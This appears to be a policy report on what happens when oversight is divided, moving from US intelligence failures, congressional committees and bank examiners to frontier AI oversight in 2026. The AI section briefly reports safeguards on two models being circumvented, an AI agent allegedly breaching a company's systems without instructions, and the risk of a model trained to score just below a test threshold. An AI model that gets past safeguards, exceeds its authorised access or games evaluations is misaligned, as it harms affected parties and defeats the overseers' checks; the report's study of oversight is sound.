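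Several agencies also failed to see the same danger. The FBI dismissed threats one at a time without considering what they added up to. According to the Senate report, quoted by CBS News, officials failed to give warning partly because they "could not conceive" that rioters would overrun the Capitol. But the day before the attack, the head of intelligence at the FBI's Washington office wrote that the situation had "huge potential to be a hot mess", in an email quoted in Lawfare's *A New Senate Report Undermines FBI Excuses About Jan. 6*.

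### Overload, law, searches and mistakes

Overload is the best alternative explanation for Detroit, because two agencies with too much to review could both miss a danger even if neither left the work to the other. KPBS (2010) reported that a few dozen NCTC staff had to process thousands of names a day from more than 30 agencies and networks. The centre's analysts had access to more than 28 databases, most with their own log-on. In San Diego, one agent and one analyst reviewed nearly 20,000 items related to Aulaqi in 16 months.

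Overload explains less about the Hasan lead, because by the time San Diego criticised Washington's work, both offices knew about the warning and only had to decide which of them would do more. Overload also did more harm because the FBI had set no deadline for assigning routine leads, so a busy office could easily put them off. Supervisors had five business days to assign a threat that came through Guardian, the FBI's threat-tracking system.

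More warnings can also make overload worse. After Detroit, officials nominated so many people for the watchlist that the Intelligence Community Review Panel feared the new warnings would hide the important ones.

In some cases, the law did limit what agencies could do. The FBI could search Tsarnaev's computers only in a full investigation, and when agents searched them after the bombing, they found instructions for making the bombs. The NCTC was largely kept out of the preparations for 6 January by the legal limit on its role in domestic terrorism.

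Elsewhere, officials often had more authority than they used because they followed a stricter rule than the real one, as with the wall before 2001. The Washington task force thought interviewing Hasan might harm his career and break an FBI rule that agents use the least intrusive method. The Webster Commission found that the rule did not prevent further inquiry. In the days before 6 January, FBI and DHS staff wrongly believed they could report online threats only if they judged them credible. DHS analysts were especially cautious because critics had accused their office of collecting too much about racial justice protesters in 2020.

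Better searches would have helped most in Detroit, where a search that allowed for misspellings would probably have found the visa. In Boston, Tsarnaev's watchlist entries did not match the FBI's own record, because the Russian warning gave two wrong birth dates and the FBI's translation spelled his name differently. But better searches would have helped less there. When the Justice Department's inspector general had the FBI run searches the agent had skipped, they turned up little new about Tsarnaev.

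Individual mistakes mattered too. An agent in San Diego considered sending the Defense Department a report on Hasan, but a colleague misread "Comm Officer" in Hasan's record as "communications officer" instead of "commissioned officer". The agent feared that Hasan might see the report, so he did not send it.

Official reviews may understate the importance of such mistakes, because a new procedure is easier to recommend than better judgement. The Webster Commission did not think it fair to hold the staff responsible for the shooting. Nobody lost their job after the Detroit review, according to The Christian Science Monitor's article *John Brennan*.

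Even so, individual error cannot explain why two FBI offices each thought the other was responsible for Hasan. Unclear ownership probably also contributed to the Detroit failure, since no NCTC office had the job of following up lesser threats. The role of unclear ownership on 6 January is harder to separate from the shared disbelief that rioters could take the Capitol. The Boston case offers almost no evidence that unclear ownership contributed.

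### The warnings that do not lead to inquiries

Three months before Detroit, US agencies stopped Najibullah Zazi's plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA had intercepted an email in which Zazi, who lived in Colorado, asked an al-Qaeda contact about making explosives. It told the FBI, which took charge of the case and followed Zazi to New York. New York police detectives asked an imam about Zazi, and the imam warned him. Zazi flew home to Colorado, and the FBI arrested him about a week later. He pleaded guilty in 2010.

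The case supports giving each warning an owner, and shows that a second agency's help can put an investigation at risk. But the FBI started with an email that pointed directly to one man, while analysts had only fragments about Abdulmutallab, so this one success cannot show whether clear ownership or better evidence made the difference.

Researchers struggle to find enough successes to compare, because agencies keep many of them secret and, as the House Intelligence Committee noted, good news attracts little attention. The cases they do see came to light because they ended badly, and these may not resemble the rest. The Intelligence Community Review Panel compared its work to the investigation of a single plane crash, which seldom reveals a problem with the whole industry.

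Inquiries that examine only failures cannot show whether agencies are more likely to mishandle a warning when its ownership is unclear. Suppose agencies share 1,000 warnings in a year and mishandle 12, and inquiries find that ownership was unclear for 10 of those 12. If ownership was unclear for 833 of the 1,000 warnings, agencies mishandled 1.2 percent of warnings whether or not they had a clear owner. If it was unclear for only 500, agencies mishandled 2 percent of the warnings without a clear owner and 0.4 percent of the others. The inquiries would find the same thing in both cases.

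Inquiries can still show how a failure happened. The Webster Commission interviewed the people who handled the Hasan lead and learned what each office had expected the other to do. That is much better evidence of what went wrong than the fact that two offices had the lead. An inquiry into one failure cannot show how often such misunderstandings occur, or how often someone clears them up in time.

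To find out, researchers would have to sample warnings instead of attacks. They could use the FBI's records from before Fort Hood to compare threats in Guardian, which had deadlines and an audit, with routine leads, which the same offices could leave unread for weeks. Reviewers with security clearances could judge how well agents handled each threat or lead without knowing what the suspect later did. The researchers would need to compare leads of similar seriousness, since agents may have put the most alarming ones in Guardian.

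## What happens when one body answers to several overseers?

A government department or a bank can prepare for its overseers' visits or look for a more lenient overseer. The best evidence on the effects of having several overseers comes from congressional committees and US bank examiners.

### From 88 committees to 108

Until the 1970s, Congress mostly trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves. Subcommittees of the Armed Services committees nominally oversaw the CIA, but many people thought they were too close to it to be objective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. After journalists reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, Congress investigated and then created the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1976 and the House one in 1977. The older overseers kept their roles. Committees for the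 armed services, foreign affairs, the judiciary, appropriations and, later, homeland security also oversee parts of intelligence work.

Congress also divides control over each programme between an authorising committee, which writes the law that permits it, and an appropriations committee, which decides how much money it gets. Most intelligence money comes through the defence spending bill, so the Intelligence committees can approve a programme that the appropriators then decline to fund.

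The 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and proposed two remedies. Congress could create a joint intelligence committee of the House and Senate, or it could give a single committee in each chamber the power to both authorise and fund intelligence. The commissioners suggested only seven or nine members from each chamber, so that each member would feel more responsible for the work.

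Oversight of the new Department of Homeland Security was even more divided. Its leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees, and one expert witness told the Commission that this was perhaps the largest obstacle to the department's development. The Commission did not publish an estimate of the time lost. It wanted each chamber to choose one main committee for homeland security, but the number of committees seems to have grown instead. *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014) cites a 2010 National Public Radio count of 108, though the two counts may not have used the same rules.

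### What Congress changed

The Senate adopted several of the smaller proposals in October 2004. It abolished the eight-year term limit for members of its Intelligence Committee, reduced the committee from 17 members to 15, and created a subcommittee for oversight. It also called for a new appropriations subcommittee on intelligence, but the House Intelligence Committee reported in 2026 that the Senate had never set one up.

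In January 2007 the House created a panel of up to 13 members, including three from the Intelligence Committee, to study intelligence budgets. The panel could only make recommendations, because the existing defence subcommittee kept its power over the spending bill. The House disbanded the panel four years later. Since then, a few appropriators have taken part in the Intelligence Committee's hearings and briefings.

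Neither chamber adopted either of the Commission's main remedies, which would have required powerful committees to give up jurisdiction. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2026 that oversight was as hard to reform as ever and that the need to strengthen it had grown. Jamil Jaffer, who had also urged a smaller ODNI, told members that the committee had tried to prioritise certain overhead collection programmes, which include spy satellites, but could not get the appropriators' support. John Pistole, a former deputy director of the FBI, said testifying before both kinds of committee was "cumbersome".

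The House Intelligence Committee, which would gain power if it controlled the money, agreed that Congress should align authorisation and funding more closely. The dispute over collection programmes is weak evidence of a failure, because the appropriators may have been right to spend the money elsewhere.

### The warning from atomic energy

The Commission wanted to model its joint committee on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In the Center for American Progress' *Taking the Right Steps to Improve Intelligence Oversight*, Scott Lilly called that committee's history "catastrophic". He wrote that it had uncritically advocated for the nuclear programmes it was supposed to watch and had kept the rest of Congress from learning about environmental damage at weapons plants. Congress abandoned it after 31 years. By the time Lilly wrote, cleaning up the plants had cost $50 billion, and some estimates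 of the final bill were above $250 billion.

Lilly complained that the Commission had never explained why one committee would do a better job than two. It had heard no witnesses from the Appropriations Committee, which had its own investigators and, in his view, had recently done much of the best oversight of intelligence. He also cited a history of the atomic energy committee by Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who found that the joint arrangement gave Congress fewer alternatives. Lilly preferred to keep both kinds of committee but have them hold joint hearings and check each other's bills.

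The atomic energy committee shows that a single overseer can fail badly, but not that a second one would have done better. Before 1975, the House and Senate each had a subcommittee for the CIA, and both subcommittees neglected the job. A second committee protects against capture only if its members do not share the sympathies of the first. Appropriators have some reason to be more sceptical, because they must weigh intelligence programmes against everything else the government could buy. Lilly's case is therefore strongest against merging authorisation with funding.

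Supporters of overlap also argue that it lets more members of Congress learn about secret programmes, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Critics reply that it leaves the Intelligence committees with too little authority and expertise. O'Connell thought it was unclear which effect would be larger, and until recently nobody had much data.

### What federal executives reported

Clinton and his co-authors surveyed federal executives in 2007 and 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress and George W. Bush, a Republican, was president. They contacted 6,690 administrators and programme managers, and 2,225 of them, from 128 agencies and bureaus, answered at least some of the questions.

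The executives rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees each had over their agency's policy decisions. Clinton and colleagues subtracted the committees' rating from the White House's to get a score between −4, where Congress dominated completely, and +4, where the White House did. The executives also estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency, choosing from six ranges between none and nine or more.

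The White House had more influence relative to Congress over agencies overseen by more committees. Each step up in range, such as from one or two committees to three or four, was associated with a 0.22-point increase in that relative influence. The difference between no committees and nine or more would therefore be about 1.1 points. That is roughly the change if an executive rated the White House's influence "a good bit" in both cases but lowered Congress's from "a good bit" to "some".

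When the researchers compared executives within the same agency, the effect was about 0.08 points for each range. This result is more convincing because differences between agencies cannot explain it, but it also suggests that the effect is modest.

The researchers considered several other explanations. An agency with many tasks might attract more committees and also be harder for Congress to control, and a president might concentrate on the same agencies that interest Congress. The pattern remained after they allowed for both possibilities and for the political leanings of agencies and executives. They also checked whether committees got involved in response to growing presidential control. Executives who said the White House was getting more involved did not report more committees, and the rules that set committees' jurisdictions change slowly.

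It is less clear why more committees would weaken Congress. They might disagree about what an agency should do, or they might agree but struggle to organise a response because each leaves the work to the others. Clinton and colleagues compared the political positions of 30 agencies with those of the committees overseeing them. For 25 of the agencies, at least one committee was to the agency's left and another to its right, so almost any attempt to change the agency's policy would have met opposition. But the president's advantage grew with the number of committees and had no clear link to how far apart their views were. This suggests a coordination problem, though the researchers considered the evidence too weak to be sure.

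Even Congress has had trouble working out which committees oversee which agencies. In 1993 a joint committee on the organisation of Congress analysed the question in three ways, including a telephone survey of agency staff. It decided against matching committees to government departments because it thought the executive branch should reorganise first.

Individual members of Congress have good reasons to leave this arrangement as it is. A seat on a committee that oversees homeland security can help a member obtain grants, disaster relief and visas for constituents. Each member can benefit while Congress as a whole loses influence over the department's policy.

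The study measured only what executives believed, under one president and one Congress. It also measured Congress's influence relative to the president's, so it cannot show whether adding committees reduces Congress's influence in absolute terms. And influence over policy is different from catching failures. An agency might ignore what ten committees want and still behave better because any of them could expose a scandal. *Congress in the Administrative State*, an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that oversight hearings significantly affect what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed for oversight.

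In the survey, executives at the Department of Homeland Security reported an average of about seven or eight committees actively overseeing it. The survey did not ask about subcommittees, and different parts of the department may deal with different committees. Still, most of its managers probably deal with far fewer overseers than the full count of 108.

### Taking turns to examine a bank

A bank chartered by a US state has two main supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it is not. Examiners visit the bank, review its loans and meet its managers. They rate its condition from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) based on six factors, including its capital, earnings and management. A poor rating can raise the price of the bank's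 deposit insurance and prevent it from opening branches or merging.

Regulators' strictness is usually hard to compare because banks can choose their regulators by choosing their charters. A regulator that gives bad ratings may be strict, or it may just have weak banks. But under the Riegle Act of 1994, state and federal examiners can take turns examining the same bank, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Whose turn it is depends on the schedule, not the bank's condition. Over thousands of examinations, both sets of examiners should therefore see banks in similar health on average, and any consistent difference in ratings should come from the examiners.

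*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare ratings of about 6,600 banks between 1996 and 2010. The table shows who was responsible when a rating changed.

| Change in rating | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

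Federal ratings were on average about 0.1 points worse than state ratings. That is small on a five-point scale, but a bank's rating seldom changes, and the gap was about a third of the normal variation in one bank's ratings over time. The gap was largest for management quality, which probably leaves the most room for judgement. State examiners also reversed some of the federal downgrades, so the average rating tended to worsen after a federal visit and improve after a state one.

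Banks responded to the difference by reporting more bad loans, lower profits and more capital after federal examinations, although the changes were small. The researchers found no sign that banks cut lending. Some banks began adjusting their figures in the six months before the federal examiners arrived, which is easier when a bank can predict which examiner is coming next.

### Were the state examiners too lenient?

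Agarwal and colleagues found several signs that the gap between examiners arose because the states were too soft, rather than because the federal agencies were too harsh. States with a larger gap had more bank failures, and the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets there at bigger discounts. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap in a bank's past ratings also raised its likelihood of later becoming a "problem bank" by 40 percent.

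The finding about problem banks is weaker than it looks because regulators define a problem bank as one rated 4 or 5, so the researchers were partly using examiners' opinions to predict examiners' later opinions. Actual failures are better evidence, but a local recession could both cause failures and make state examiners reluctant to be strict. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014), as published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, says that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective, whereas the 2013 version said that it does.

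State examiners were more lenient when the local economy was weak. An increase of one standard deviation in state unemployment widened the gap by about half. The researchers suggest that state regulators were trying to protect local jobs and lending. The gap was smaller in states that spent more of their budgets on training or had more experienced examiners. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were stricter, which is evidence against the common suspicion that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them.

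The state supervisors' professional association, CSBS, disputed an earlier version of the study. CSBS (2012) wrote that state and federal examiners share information and often work together, so nobody should treat their ratings as independent. It also disputed that a harsher rating must be the correct one, and argued that local supervisors understand conditions that a national agency may miss. It saw a "productive tension" between state and federal supervisors.

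CSBS had an interest in defending its members, but it was right that the study could not establish the correct rating for any bank. The point about cooperation is less damaging to the study, because examiners who consult each other should give more similar ratings. Cooperation would therefore not explain why federal ratings were consistently worse.

### Both examiners every year

The start of the rotation is a more direct test of the value of a second examiner. Before it, state and federal supervisors both oversaw a bank in every examination cycle, and afterwards they alternated. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks that made this change with similar national banks and savings institutions, whose supervision had not changed in the same way. The rotating banks' ratings improved by about 0.08 points compared with the others, and they reported fewer bad loans.

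The more likely explanation is that the stricter examiner was now leading only half of the examinations, though the banks might have become healthier. On an 18-month rotation, a small bank could go three years between federal examinations. A problem that only the federal examiners would have caught could grow for most of that time. The rotation did reduce the burden on banks, as intended, and their expenses fell.

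The researchers doubted that state examiners were making quick checks and leaving the thorough ones to federal examiners, which could still have made alternating a sensible way to save money. An examiner making a quick check would not normally reverse the result of a thorough one, but state examiners often raised ratings after federal examiners had lowered them. State examiners were also most lenient in bad economic times, when banks most needed careful examination.

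Federal examiners were valuable because they had less reason than state examiners to protect the local economy. If only the states had examined the banks, the banks would have faced just the more lenient examiners, so having fewer supervisors would not necessarily have made them safer.

These results apply most clearly to small, fairly healthy banks. The rotation covered only banks whose previous rating was 1 or 2, and banks averaged about $95 million to $160 million in assets at the start of the study, depending on their type. Large banks have more money to spend on dealing with regulators and can switch charters more easily.

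Some banks may have taken advantage of differences between supervisors. States with more lenient examiners attracted more banks, both newly chartered ones and ones that had moved. This fits the fear that a body with several possible overseers will choose the most lenient, though banks may also have preferred those states for other reasons.

### Who can act alone

Dividing oversight could weaken the overseers best placed to act, which were Congress as a whole and, in banking, the federal examiners. But the evidence conflicts on whether overlap itself was the problem. Agencies overseen by more committees were less responsive to Congress, while banks faced stricter supervision when both examiners were involved every time.

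The difference probably comes from what each overseer can do without the others' consent. State and federal examiners usually agree on a rating when they work together, but each can issue its own if they disagree. A congressional committee can hold a hearing alone, but it needs support from other committees and both chambers to change an agency's legal powers or budget. The president can often act first and leave Congress to organise a response. The studies also measured different things (the strictness of ratings and influence over policy), and two bank examiners can coordinate more easily than seven or eight committees.

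Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, had two federal overseers in 2008. The Office of Thrift Supervision was its main regulator, and the FDIC insured its deposits. A congressional investigation largely blamed the failure on delayed corrective action, which Agarwal and colleagues trace to inconsistent oversight by the two agencies. The FDIC had a strong reason to worry, because a failure could have used up its insurance fund. But it had only backup authority over the bank, and CSBS notes that the FDIC board's own policy had severely restricted the use of that authority.

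## How oversight of frontier AI is divided in 2026

The FDIC had only backup authority over Washington Mutual, and US agencies have even less authority over frontier AI. No federal law requires developers to show the government a new model before releasing it. Current oversight relies on presidential orders, companies' promises, and powers that Congress created for other purposes, and much of it dates from June 2026 or later.

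### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mainly concerns AI that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It told agencies to design a voluntary review for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the government sets. Under the order, a review would go like this:

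1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests and consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defences of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure.
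5. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it chooses.

Under the order, a release does not depend on what the reviewers find, and these provisions cannot be read as authority for a mandatory licence or approval. A reviewer who finds a serious danger can warn the developer but would need some other legal power to stop the release.

The executive order's 30-day period was a compromise. A rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days may be plenty for running a fixed set of tests, but it is a short time to look for abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

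The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss dangers if it is too short, if major developers decline to take part, or if the government defines covered models too narrowly. The developers that decline may be the ones that expect bad results, since they have the most reason to stay away. The definition is already narrow in one respect, because the tests measure only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

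The NSA director decides which models are covered, but responsibility for the rest of the review is much less clear. The order told the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA, its cyber-defence agency) to design the framework jointly. They had to consult two White House advisers and the Commerce Department, which BGR found was a late addition. The Congressional Research Service lists the voluntary framework under two separate tasks, one led by the NSA and the other by the Treasury. In October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department was managing the reviews, which had already covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

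These accounts are compatible if three departments designed the framework and a fourth runs it. But the order does not assign anyone to decide how to respond to a bad result, and a developer could reasonably be unsure which department to call.

The framework might answer that question, but outsiders cannot check. It was due by 1 August, and the administration had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner could not tell which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The tests should be kept secret because a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold, but that does not justify hiding the deadlines or the names of the responsible offices.

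Funding is another gap, since the order relies on money that agencies already have. The order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would find software weaknesses and coordinate repairs, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget year.

### Agencies that are also customers

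On 5 June Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires the AI systems they use to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also directs the secretaries of defence and energy, the DNI and the NSA director to help companies secure their data centres and most advanced technology, for example by sharing information and testing systems together. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the aim as protecting models from foreign adversaries, which is a separate task from preventing the models from harming the public.

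The memorandum also calls for closer partnerships with the companies, and the Defense Department was already a major customer. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum. The NSA, which decides which models are covered, is part of the same department. A customer has good reason to want a reliable product, but it also wants it soon. The FAA had a similar conflict before 2001, when it had to both regulate and promote the airlines.

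### A testing centre with $10 million

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the federal government's closest equivalent to a specialist overseer of AI models. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the test results.

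A November 2026 Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, described a centre in poor shape. The centre, CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At an assumed $250,000 a year per employee, that would pay for 40 people and no computing power. A new director appointed in April lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also been acting director.

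CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, whose models CAISSI tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Supporters of the closer relationship think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry.

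Both could be right. The DNI's history shows how much an office with weak legal powers can gain from a president's attention, and a warning about a model is more useful when it quickly reaches somebody who can act on it. But officials can feel political pressure without being given an order. Before the Iraq war, the Energy Department was reluctant to contradict the administration's case, even though its analyst denied that anyone had applied pressure.

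CAISI's informal reporting and its halt in publication make each other worse. If CAISI still published its results, outsiders could notice when the White House ignored or contradicted one. If it reported through a formal channel, an inspector general could at least find out later who had been warned. Without either, a finding could disappear without anyone outside the government knowing it had existed.

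### What the companies promised

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies are to use the new term in official documents. The term refers to AI in general, including systems that are in no sense superhuman.

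The promises about safety came in a separate document on the same day, titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord adds that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

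Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the first deadlines, which the White House published in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a first board meeting to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline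 for finishing their work.

The deadlines are an improvement because outsiders can at least see whether a company has hired an auditor, though they will find it harder to judge whether the auditor is good. Companies choose their own auditors, and US banking gives some reason to worry about that, because states with more lenient examiners attracted more banks.

Curi reports that Scott Kupor, a federal official who works on AI policy, and some of his colleagues believe audits and reports to boards have legal consequences that rival traditional government oversight. Their argument rests on securities law, which penalises companies for misleading investors. This gives a company good reason to report its audit honestly, but it does not require the model to be safe. A board could accurately disclose weak controls and release the model anyway.

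### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, names three other members: Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. All three are now vice chairs. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

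Trump assigned the Force to coordinate federal AI work so that the United States keeps its lead, but did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Clayton said the Force would review existing law and explore what Congress might do. By mid-October it was concentrating on using current law to make companies behave responsibly, according to Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026).

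Its members disagree about how much oversight there should be. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews, while Michael is wary of anything that might slow development. Clayton sees falling behind other countries as a danger in itself, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high."

Clayton now leads both the intelligence community and, as the White House's "AI czar", broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). One advantage is that he can see secret intelligence about foreign AI programmes and also talk directly to the companies. In the summer of 2001, different people held the general warnings and the specific cases.

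The disadvantage is that, in the view of former officials, advising the president and managing the intelligence agencies could each fill a DNI's day even without work on AI. Clayton also has no direct control over most of the departments involved. Executive Order 14409 does not mention the DNI, so his influence over the reviews depends on the president and on the goodwill of the Treasury, Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security departments.

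The Force may not last long either. According to Curi, it is due to work for 120 days. If that period began with Trump's announcement, it ends on about 1 February, a day after the companies' last deadline, so someone else may have to check whether they met it. Kupor suggested that the Force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, though he thought it was too early to know.

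### Jobs with and without an owner

The table shows who did each of the main jobs in early December 2026.

| Job | Who does it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving models before release | The agencies in the June order's review, and CAISSI | Developers do not have to submit a model |
| Testing models | The NSA for hacking abilities, CAISSI, and the developers | The June order does not require tests for biological or other dangers |
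| Seeing classified threats | The NSA, the DNI and other intelligence agencies | Auditors hired by companies may not be able to see the classified tests |
| Delaying a release | The developer, or the Commerce Department through export rules | No federal law written for the purpose |
| Repairing software weaknesses | The Treasury's clearinghouse, with the NSA and CISA | Companies take part voluntarily, and the funding is unclear |
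| Handling a model that acts out of control | The developer, and the FBI if there may have been a crime | No named federal owner |
| Checking the companies' promises | Auditors and board committees | No public body with a clear duty to check |
| Informing the public | Mainly the companies | CAISSI has stopped publishing |

Oversight overlaps most in testing for hacking abilities, where the developer, the NSA, CAISI and soon an external auditor may all examine the same model. This could be useful if they use different methods, but each might also assume that another has done the difficult tests, especially as the NSA's are secret. The Congressional Research Service adds that sharing information creates a security risk, because federal systems holding details of many models would be an attractive target for thieves.

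The clearest gap concerns AI models that act on their own. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers illegally. That wording fits a person using a chatbot to commit a crime better than an AI agent that breaks in without instructions. Duball describes a lawsuit already brought against OpenAI over a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The claimants argue that the autonomous nature of the incident is no defence.

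### Eighteen days in June

The government took its most forceful action against a frontier model so far ten days after Trump signed the June order, and it did not use the order's review. Anthropic had released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June, according to its announcement. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reconstructs what happened next.

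Security researchers at Amazon, which also develops AI models, reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Bessent about it. Within about a day, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

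Amazon, a private company, noticed the problem, the treasury secretary heard about it, Commerce Secretary Lutnick acted, and Anthropic decided how to comply. It is not publicly known whether the NSA, CAISI or any other independent expert checked Amazon's finding first. Lutnick's letter is not officially public, though Bloomberg has reported its contents. Anthropic said the letter "did not provide specific details" of the government's concern.

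The legal basis is also in dispute. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export. But a *Harvard Law Review* analysis cited by Rasser observed that the software stays in the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his legal authority.

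Officials acted within about a day, so the problem was not diffusion of responsibility. But before they acted, somebody should have checked whether the danger was real and how serious it was. Without that check, nobody outside the government can tell whether the 18-day shutdown prevented an attack or was a response to a false alarm. The shutdown was also a crude tool, since a targeted restriction might have been enough if a review had found that one safeguard needed repair.

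Bad feeling between the government and Anthropic makes the decision even harder to judge. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic tried to limit how its models could be used. Michael, now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, publicly called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar". Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude from this that personal animosity played a part in the June decision, but he says his case for a structured review process does not depend on that.

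The episode may also have made the "voluntary" 30-day review less voluntary in practice. Developers now know that the government can take a model off the market at very short notice, which gives them a strong reason to accept the review. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

### The December warning about cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected, and both companies would finish switching to them in the first half of 2027.

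The government had already begun to respond. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026).

Detection went much better than in June. Two companies made the discovery independently, and a foreign agency confirmed it. The companies also had time to warn the government privately before the news became public. But as in June, the government depended on a company's decision to come forward. The voluntary review would not necessarily have helped, because it takes place in the 30 days before a developer shares a model with outside partners, and these models were still in the laboratory.

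Acting on the warning will be harder, because no single body can do it. The clearinghouse coordinates software repairs, but a flaw in an algorithm's mathematics can affect every product that uses it. NIST sets the civilian standards for cryptography, the NSA advises the most sensitive networks, and CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. Banks, hospitals and local utilities mostly have to replace the algorithm themselves, and each may wait for the suppliers and partners it depends on to go first. Early accounts do not make clear which agency the companies told first, or whether one official is now responsible for the whole response.

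### States, Europe and Britain

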